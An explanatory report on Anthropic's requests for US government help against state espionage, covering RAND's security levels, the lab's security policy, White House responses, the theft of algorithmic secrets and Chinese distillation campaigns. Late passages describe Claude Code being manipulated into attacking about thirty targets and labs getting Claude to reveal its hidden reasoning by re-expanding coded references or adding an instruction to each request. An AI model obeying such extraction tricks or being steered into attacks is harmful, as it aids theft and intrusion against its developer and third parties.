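# Anthropic's Requests for Government Help in Securing Frontier AI Labs

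## What labs need to protect, and why a company might need a government's help

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, is one of a small group of frontier labs, companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. It has asked the US government to help these labs guard their work against foreign intelligence services, first in a July 2023 blog post and then in a longer list of requests sent to the White House in March 2025. In 2026 it added proposals for binding security duties on the labs themselves. These requests and proposals rest on the claim that a private company can keep out criminals but needs help to keep out a determined state.

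### What a thief could take

A lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the enormous set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organisation that works on security policy, covers only this asset. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief would also need the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

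A lab also loses control of a model once it is stolen. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them, but a thief doesn't have to keep either safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressure that pushes companies to deploy models safely. Removing the safety training is also cheap. Jeffrey, who heads the nonprofit Palisade Research and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave an example in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released openly.

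Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods, sometimes only a few lines of code, that make training or running a model cheaper or better. RAND left architecture, source code and training data out of its study, partly because they are harder to secure than weights. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many more staff need to know it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, draws the same contrast with weights, which nobody can memorise. Training data is a less important target, since labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from brokers who will sell to others.

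Protecting a model's weights does not stop someone from stealing some of its abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The developer can collect those outputs through the service offered to ordinary customers, without breaking in. In September 2026, US agencies accused China-based companies of doing this to American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

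### The routes in

RAND's team compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine groups, and looked for a real attack to illustrate each. Most had one.

The familiar way to attack a lab is to break into its network. An attacker steals a password or exploits a flaw in software. Attackers especially prize "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. Jeffrey gives the example of a tool that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. It took over an iPhone by sending a message that the owner didn't have to click, then turned the phone into a recording device.

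Attackers can reach a well-defended target through its suppliers. According to Jeffrey, Chinese hackers obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors and then working inward. A lab likewise depends on cloud providers, chip makers and outside software libraries.

Attackers can also target a lab through people. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a spy as a job candidate, and the last is already a concern. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff.

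Physical access ranges from an armed break-in to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. A lab has to close all of these routes, because spending money on one does not secure the others.

It is hard to establish how often any of this has happened to a frontier lab. RAND counted one, arguably two, cases in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. It cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak was a known state operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of weight theft up to December 2025. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of advanced state attacks never become public, so the lack of public cases proves little. That is a fair point, but it also means that a lack of public cases could never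 count as evidence against the concern.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defined "good security" more precisely by sorting attackers into five classes, based on their resources and skill, and setting a security level (SL) for each. A lab reaches a level when it could probably stop that class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example measures |
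|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; a programme against insider threats |
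| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

Up to SL3, a company mostly applies known good practice thoroughly. From SL4, it can no longer trust software at the critical points and must build its defences into hardware, which may mean rearranging data centres. Because an attacker may hold many zero-days at once, RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

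RAND stated that SL5 was "currently not possible". A commercial model has to serve customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, such as a tamper-resistant device that could run AI models while keeping the weights sealed inside. Other measures resemble how intelligence agencies protect their own secrets. RAND therefore judged that reaching SL5 in full would "likely require assistance from the national security community".

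The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority. If the second group is right, labs could not reach SL5 even with government help.

Design work on SL5 has advanced since then, though a working facility is still some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the level, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out an architecture for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models.

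In the report's acknowledgments, RAND lists Jason Clinton, then head of security at Anthropic, among the experts who contributed, and cautions that not all of them support every conclusion. Of RAND's 32 interviewees, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government national security personnel. These people know the problem best, but they also stand to gain from closer ties between labs and agencies. RAND's scale is the best common yardstick available, but their interest makes it weaker as independent evidence that labs need government help.

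### The argument for state help, and the answer to it

The argument for government help starts with how much states spend on cyber operations. RAND cites a US military budget of at least $3.7 billion for them in 2020, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Even North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million. These totals overstate what one lab faces, because an intelligence service has many targets, and Jeffrey conceded that even the best services must choose among them. Still, a service that has already built its tools can use them against one more company at little extra cost, and a frontier lab is an obvious candidate for a top target.

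AI developers lack the classified intelligence on threats that governments hold, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a lab may be defending against outdated methods of attack. It also can't easily tell how well its defences work. Companies hire specialists to attack them as a test, but Jeffrey pointed out that state hackers are better than even the best of these specialists, who cannot plant spies or threaten people. He thought governments were better placed to screen staff, too, because employment law restricts what a company may ask applicants.

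A theft would hurt the lab, but much of the harm would fall on others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists the loss to a country's competitiveness alongside the loss to the business, since a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead. Nevo gives a starker case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If a foreign power hid a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer, so it would have little commercial reason to look for the backdoor. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Jeffrey guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he called the figure rough.

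This last step seems the strongest of the three, and it supports a rather different conclusion from the first two. A firm that spends too little because its rivals do will still spend too little after a classified briefing. The remedy for underinvestment is public money or a legal requirement, and the essay for IFP allows for both. It proposes government-owned secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, and research into tools whose use the state could later require.

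One objection to this case for government help is that labs could adopt many of the measures on RAND's list without a spy agency if they were willing to work more slowly. The clearest example is cutting the number of people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts held that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. A lab racing its competitors has a strong reason to delay such measures, and saying that it needs the government's help gives it a respectable excuse. Some labs' security plans also had gaps that the government had not caused. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed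 to a concrete security benchmark for comparable models.

In early 2024, Jeffrey guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. That was some progress, since two years earlier Anthropic's entire security team had been Jeffrey and one colleague, both part-time. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that reviews still put both companies at or just below SL3 in December 2026. RAND's appeal to the national security community concerned SL5, so by those ratings the companies still had a good deal to do first.

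Governments are imperfect protectors. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the personal questionnaires that applicants for security clearances fill in. Jeffrey, who favours a partnership, also worried that the state might end up with exclusive control of a very powerful technology.

### What Anthropic asked for in 2023

Anthropic first asked for this help in *Frontier Model Security*, a post published on 25 July 2023. The post asked government to treat advanced AI as something like critical infrastructure, a category that covers sectors such as financial services, and suggested making it a special sub-sector of the existing information technology sector. The aim was for labs and agencies to share information so that every lab could better resist well-resourced attackers.

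The post also listed things labs should do. Anthropic wanted "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host or run a frontier model. Under this rule, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs access must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a reason. Anthropic also asked NIST, the US standards agency, to extend its guidance on secure software development to cover AI models.

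Anthropic was already adopting both practices itself, and it proposed that the government require them in its contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Most labs rent computers from the big cloud companies, so purchasing rules would work much like general regulation and could come sooner. A 2021 executive order on federal purchasing had previously led software firms to invest heavily in the same NIST standards. Anthropic also wrote that mandatory security measures might eventually be appropriate.

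The request for special status has made limited progress. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that the data centre industry, a broader group than the labs, was still not designated as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency was responsible for leading the response to an attack on it.

### What Anthropic undertook to do itself

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. The policy requires a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025, defines the security half of ASL-3 as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

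The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that target many organisations at once. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would add little to the harm they could already do. That may well be right about weapons, but the reasoning is weaker for a state that wants the model in order to catch up in AI.

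The same version narrowed the promise to protect against insiders. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The new footnote excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined to include anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or the right to request that access. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception for employees.

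Anthropic activated the standard that month when it released Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 new controls, including the two-party rule from 2023. The most unusual was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, the limit makes stealing them slow enough that defenders have time to notice. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy out. Anthropic called its limit preliminary. It had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and the figure at launch was 5.2 per cent.

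Anthropic left defence against states that target the company to a later standard, ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. That October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had prototyped how its main workflows and infrastructure would look under "extreme security practices".

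## The March 2025 submission to the White House

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House a longer and more specific list of requests. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public for proposals for the new Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) made eight requests about lab security, alongside others on chip exports, model testing, energy and the government's own use of AI. It expected that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could appear as soon as late 2026 or 2027, leaving little time to prepare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, spoke publicly about the subject four days later.

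### Why the theft of one model would matter

Anthropic argued that individual AI systems already had valuations in the "high billions of dollars", so skilled thieves would want them. Building these systems also took computing power that the United States had denied to some countries through export controls on advanced chips. A country that couldn't buy enough chips to train a frontier model could steal the weights of one instead. Anthropic concluded that the theft of even one frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

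The first two steps hold up well, but the conclusion is somewhat overstated. In its July 2025 reply to the finished Action Plan, Anthropic itself wrote that a model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it has while it works on a task, and that China had a major shortage of AI chips. A thief short of chips could run a stolen model only on a limited scale and would still struggle to train its successor, so the controls would still have some effect. The loss would still be serious, because an intelligence service could do a lot of damage with a modest number of copies.

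### The eight requests

Anthropic first asked for classified and unclassified channels through which labs and the US intelligence agencies could exchange warnings. It wanted these to resemble an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which companies in one sector share warnings about threats with each other and with government. An agency may see hackers preparing an attack abroad, but only the lab can see what happens on its own network. The channels would carry reports of foreign actors misusing AI models as well as news of ordinary hacking, so labs would send information as well as receive it. Anthropic's own monitoring, for example, detected an attack that the think tank CNAS (2026) described in March 2026, in which humans had only supervised the AI's work.

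Two further requests concerned intelligence about rivals. Anthropic wanted labs to work regularly with intelligence agencies, including those of the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), to monitor what adversaries' AI could do. If an agency obtains a foreign lab's documents, a researcher at an American lab would probably know which details matter, while the agency may not. Anthropic also asked the government to make adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority, arguing that this would provide strategic warning and support export controls. Agencies have a limited number of analysts and linguists, and official priorities decide what they work on. Neither measure would stop a thief directly, though a rival's sudden leap in ability might be the first sign of a theft.

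Lab staff need security clearances to read classified warnings, and the government grants clearances after investigating a person's background. Anthropic asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the industry.

The next two requests went to NIST. One was for cyber and physical security standards for the clusters of thousands of linked chips on which labs train models and run them for users. General standards for office networks give little guidance on, for example, how much data should be able to leave a cluster in an hour. A shared standard would let a lab tell its cloud provider exactly what to build and let customers compare labs.

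The other request was for standards on confidential computing. Encryption ordinarily protects data on a disk or in transit over a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to use it, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted in the machine's memory. The processor decrypts them only inside a sealed area that even the operating system can't read. Before the owner releases the key, the chip must prove with a digital signature that it is genuine and is running approved software. A hacker who had taken over the server, or a dishonest technician at the cloud company, could copy only encrypted data.

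The technique does not stop an employee who is allowed to change the approved software, and hardware gives off signals that encryption doesn't hide. The political scientist Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites an attack that revealed a small model's architecture through its hardware's electricity consumption.

Anthropic also wanted the government to use its purchasing power to create "meaningful incentives" for better security in systems that support federal work. This would partly solve the problem of competition, because a lab could win contracts by spending more on security. Anthropic's last request was for the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such models might need safeguards against both theft and their own unwanted actions.

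None of the eight proposals would require a lab to reach a particular level of security. Purchasing rules would put some pressure on labs that sell to the government, and the study might recommend requirements later. The government would do the rest of the work. The agenda was narrower than Anthropic's in 2023, which had left room for mandatory measures.

### One warning, with and without a clearance

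A hypothetical case shows what faster clearances would change. Suppose an American agency intercepts messages in which a foreign hacking group discusses a flaw in one brand of network switch and names a lab that uses it. If nobody at the lab has a clearance, the agency must write a warning that doesn't reveal how it learned of the plan. Officials argue over the wording and cut details to protect the source, which makes the warning vaguer. A week later, the lab's network engineer reads that state-linked hackers are interested in AI companies and that firms should update their equipment. The engineer has seen a dozen similar notices, so he or she schedules the work for next month.

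An engineer with a clearance could go to a secure room the next morning and learn the brand of the switch and that the lab is the target. The engineer couldn't tell uncleared colleagues the reason, but by that afternoon could have the switches disconnected from the systems that hold the weights.

A clearance would not be enough by itself, though. The agency would still have to decide that this engineer needed to see this report, and the lab would need a secure room nearby. Most of the people doing the repair would have no clearance. A quick unclassified notice that named the switch but left out the source would have been nearly as useful, so the unclassified channel may well be more useful overall than the classified one.

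### What IAPS and IST asked for

Two other organisations addressed many of the same issues in the consultation. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) also proposed classified briefings for AI developers and a pilot scheme for sharing threat information. It went further on standards, proposing that NIST write standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5, the top two levels of RAND's scale, and cover algorithms and training data as well as weights. It also proposed making AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that others were still pressing for that designation in August 2026.

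The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that was leading a task force on SL5, focused on speed. Its *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025) asked the government to help labs prepare so that they could implement SL5 within one to three months of choosing to. It also asked for limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that labs could solve shared security problems together. Anthropic's eight requests did not include an antitrust exemption, which later proved to be a gap.

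### What the White House adopted

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains one recommendation very close to what Anthropic wanted. Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies were to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" so that companies could protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The recommendation is a single sentence and includes no deadline, budget or method.

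The Plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI-related threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". This resembles Anthropic's first request, which was for a direct communication channel between frontier labs and the intelligence agencies, but the center would mainly serve organisations such as power companies and banks.

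There was a similar shift on data centres. The White House called for new technical standards for sites able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers that RAND meant SL5 to withstand. But the passage's heading limits it to military and intelligence use. The standards could still reach commercial labs indirectly, since the Plan gave industry a part in writing them and a lab that builds such a site for the government will know how to build another.

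Anthropic got most of what it asked for on intelligence about rivals. The Plan directed agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that might affect national security.

| Anthropic's request | White House response and later status |
|---|---|
| Channels between labs and intelligence agencies | General promise to collaborate, plus an AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure; the centre had no completion date in February 2026 |
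| Regular collaboration, including Five Eyes partners | Collaboration with developers promised; Five Eyes absent from the Plan's security passages |
| Higher intelligence priority for rivals' AI | Adopted in the Plan |
| Faster clearances | Absent from the Plan's security passages |
| NIST standards for clusters | Standards planned for high-security military and intelligence data centres, with NIST among the leading bodies |
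| NIST standards for confidential computing | Absent from the Plan's security passages |
| Security incentives through procurement | The Plan's new conditions for buying language models concerned ideological bias |
| Study of highly agentic models | No such study in the security passages; the nearest measure was a research programme on controlling AI systems |

Anthropic replied on the day the Plan came out. It welcomed the stronger "security coordination" and said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but did not address its lab-security requests individually. It criticized only the decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China and the lack of transparency rules for AI developers. Anthropic may have been content with the general promise on security or thought the other two disputes more urgent.

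### What existed by late 2026

Progress on the AI-ISAC was slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), knew of no completion date, and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes its official status as an "ongoing policy dialogue". CyberScoop reported that Andersen did not want a government body running in parallel to what industry was already doing. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own sharing centre, had made a related case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In June CNAS (2026) was still urging CISA to set up the new centre.

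In July 2026 the White House meanwhile announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes the group's aim as using AI to find and fix these flaws. The White House later formed an AI task force without CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA's absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

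In most of this work, the labs help protect others. The government mainly worried about what AI might do to banks and power grids, whereas Anthropic had asked for help against spies inside its own systems. The clearest exception is an OSTP memo of April 2026 that directed departments to share intelligence about foreign distillation with American developers, though The Next Web notes that it was a policy statement, not a binding rule. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to warn one another about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security argued that uncertainty about antitrust law was holding back this kind of exchange and that the federal government needed to act. IST had raised the same problem a year earlier.

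The legal basis for all this sharing was also weak. A 2015 law protects companies that pass technical signs of an attack to the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and when asked whether they would keep sharing, some companies said yes and others declined to answer, according to FDD (2026). While the AI-ISAC was still under discussion, Congress extended the law for a few months, and in November 2026 it was again close to expiring. A company's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to approve a permanent channel on that basis.

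Congress returned to the subject on 20 November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on their investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The longest of its five groups of recommendations is titled "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". The two committees had received classified briefings, and they still saw a need to recommend threat sharing sixteen months after the Action Plan. Their concern was wider than Anthropic's, covering every business that relies on a Chinese model.

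### Would the requests do harm, or too little?

Closer ties with intelligence agencies could make a lab less independent, because a company that relies on an agency for warnings may find it harder to refuse its other requests. Anthropic also wanted labs to report malicious use of their models, which raises a privacy problem because such a report may describe what a customer typed. If the report is sent through a classified channel, neither the customer nor the public can check whether the suspicion was fair. In testimony to the Senate, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) supported sharing threat intelligence but warned companies against using protecting their intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

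These are good reasons to set written limits on what labs hand over and to have someone outside the agencies check it. They are weaker reasons to refuse the warnings, because a lab that keeps its distance is still subject to the state's power. In June 2026, the US government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

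Clearances raise a different problem, because the US government normally grants them only to its own citizens and frontier labs employ many researchers from abroad. If important security decisions came to depend on secret information, foreign staff could lose influence over systems they had built, and some might leave. Balancing security against the need for foreign talent is hard. In its submission, IST asked for easier visas and even citizenship for the best AI talent, but also for fewer student visas for people from "high-threat" countries, whose intelligence services might give them tasks. Anthropic's request was modest by comparison, since a few cleared people on the security team could receive warnings while everyone else worked as before. The harm would come if the government or a cautious employer began to require clearances for research.

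Taxpayers might also ask why they should help protect a business that described itself in the submission as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country. The eight requests would cost fairly little, since they mostly involve officials' time, intelligence work and technical standards, and the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. The objection is stronger against purchasing rules, which could raise the price the government pays and favour large labs that can afford to comply. It is stronger still against schemes in which the state pays for the labs' defences.

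Arnold favours such a scheme, and criticised the Action Plan from the opposite direction in *War on the Rocks*, a national security magazine. Arnold argues that the Plan's regulation is far too light for the threat, and that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months. Arnold also considers labs strategic sites, comparable to private nuclear facilities, though they operate like ordinary technology companies, and cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI that describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

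Arnold would regulate models by level of risk. The least risky would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would face compulsory safety evaluations and state-enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For the riskiest models, the government would audit data centres, treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and require staff to hold clearances. The government would share the cost as a "strategic co-investment".

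Arnold is right that a standard NIST begins after a theft comes too late to prevent it, and the slow start of the AI-ISAC suggests that even simple measures take the government a long time. The criticism also applies to Anthropic's list, which relied on the same voluntary cooperation. But Arnold's evidence that labs are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that spies have already taken their most valuable secrets, and the remedy would cause the harms that critics of clearances fear. Foreign researchers could lose their place in the most advanced work, and outside scientists would find it much harder to check whether a dangerous model was safe. Arnold, who has written at length about the damage from excessive government secrecy, accepts more secrecy here because of what a Chinese lead in AI might mean. Someone less sure of that danger could still support the more modest parts of Anthropic's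 list, especially quick unclassified warnings and a common standard for clusters.

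## Amodei's warning about stolen "algorithmic secrets"

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei took questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its president, Michael Froman, asked what Anthropic had proposed to the White House. Amodei listed three security measures: keeping the export controls on chips, having the government test models for national security risks, and helping companies guard against industrial espionage. According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he explained the third by saying "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and said "they may be succeeding".

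China was the only country he named as a culprit, and he said it was known for large-scale industrial espionage. He cited no incident and asked for "more help" from the government without specifying what kind. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* overstated his claim, reporting that he assumed spies had already obtained sensitive information when he had only said it was possible. When the news site TechCrunch asked about the remarks, Anthropic pointed to its recent proposals to the government, so the eight requests are the best guide to the help he had in mind.

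### How a few lines can be worth $100 million

Suppose a lab plans to spend $1 billion on a training run. One of its engineers finds a better way to adjust the model's numbers at each step, and the lab can reach the same ability with 10 per cent less computing. That saves $100 million on this run and another $100 million on the next run of the same size. The change may take only a few lines of code because it alters one step, but thousands of chips repeat that step for weeks.

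Finding the right lines of code costs far more than typing them because most ideas fail. Amodei told Froman that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars training its well-known model but, like American labs, had spent billions on the research and other work around it. A thief who copies a working method avoids paying for the failed attempts.

In an essay on DeepSeek that the blogger Willison quoted, Amodei calls such gains "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of two, a lab gets the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The 10 per cent saving above is a multiplier of about 1.11. For a Chinese lab, that would be like having 11 per cent more chips, which may matter more than the money saved when export controls limit how many it can buy.

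He also told the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling roughly fourfold a year because methods kept improving. About thirteen savings of 10 per cent, compounded, produce a fall of that size, so each one equals about four weeks of ordinary progress. A single secret can therefore be worth a great deal of money but give a rival only a short boost, and a spy would have to keep stealing to make a lasting difference.

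### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A cap on outgoing data, such as the one in ASL-3, would slow a thief down. At 10 megabytes a second, copying the file would take about 2.3 days. The cap would not protect a method that fits in twenty lines of code, because those lines come to about a kilobyte and would get through in a ten-thousandth of a second. An employee could also email them or remember them.

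Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how criminals and spies had used Claude, describes an attack that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An intruder that fast would still need days to copy a large model, but could read the training code immediately.

Code can also leak by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak exposed code for a product built around the model, not the methods used to train the model, but it was a large leak from a company that takes security more seriously than most.

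Stolen training methods can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because a good method can be used directly to train the next model. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that running a stolen model would not be very difficult but that using it to develop the next one would be substantially harder.

Of Anthropic's eight requests, those about warnings and personnel best address the theft of algorithmic secrets. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service was trying to recruit a lab's engineers, it could tell a cleared member of the lab's security team which engineers were being targeted. Better intelligence on foreign labs might reveal that one was using a method previously known only to a single American lab.

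Confidential computing mainly protects weights, because engineers have to be able to read a training method to work on it. Standards for clusters would also do more to protect weights than secrets, though they could limit which employees may read the training code. Government screening of lab staff in general might protect secrets better than any of the eight requests, but it is not among them. The background checks for clearances would cover only the few people who applied for a clearance.

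### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google. US authorities arrested him in March 2024, a year before Amodei spoke. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government.

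In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage conviction because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The judge upheld the theft conviction and described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

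In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor under a law against significant theft of US trade secrets. The law also covers people who only benefit from a theft.

Amodei was right that people steal this kind of material, and Ding took 2,000 pages of it despite being an unsophisticated thief. But the case is weaker support for Amodei's request for government help, because what Ding took seems closer to plans for computing infrastructure than to a training method of a few lines, and no court has found that he worked for a state. A lab at RAND's SL3 should be able to stop an industrial spy like him on its own, so the case mostly supports stricter controls inside companies.

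### Break-ins and distillation

State hackers do steal technical know-how. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. In an earlier case, from September 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into attacking roughly thirty targets. These attacks show that states are able and willing to do such work. But the Russian-speaking group was after drone technology and diplomatic secrets, and the attacks don't by themselves show that spies have got into an AI lab.

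There is much more evidence of distillation. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic detected campaigns by seven labs based in China, and it gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
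| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China, so the labs went through middlemen who opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its own model had written them. Moonshot then saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

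The labs especially wanted the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. Because a rival could train on the full text, Anthropic hides it and sends the customer a coded reference instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Alibaba used a simpler trick, making Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer by adding an instruction to every request.

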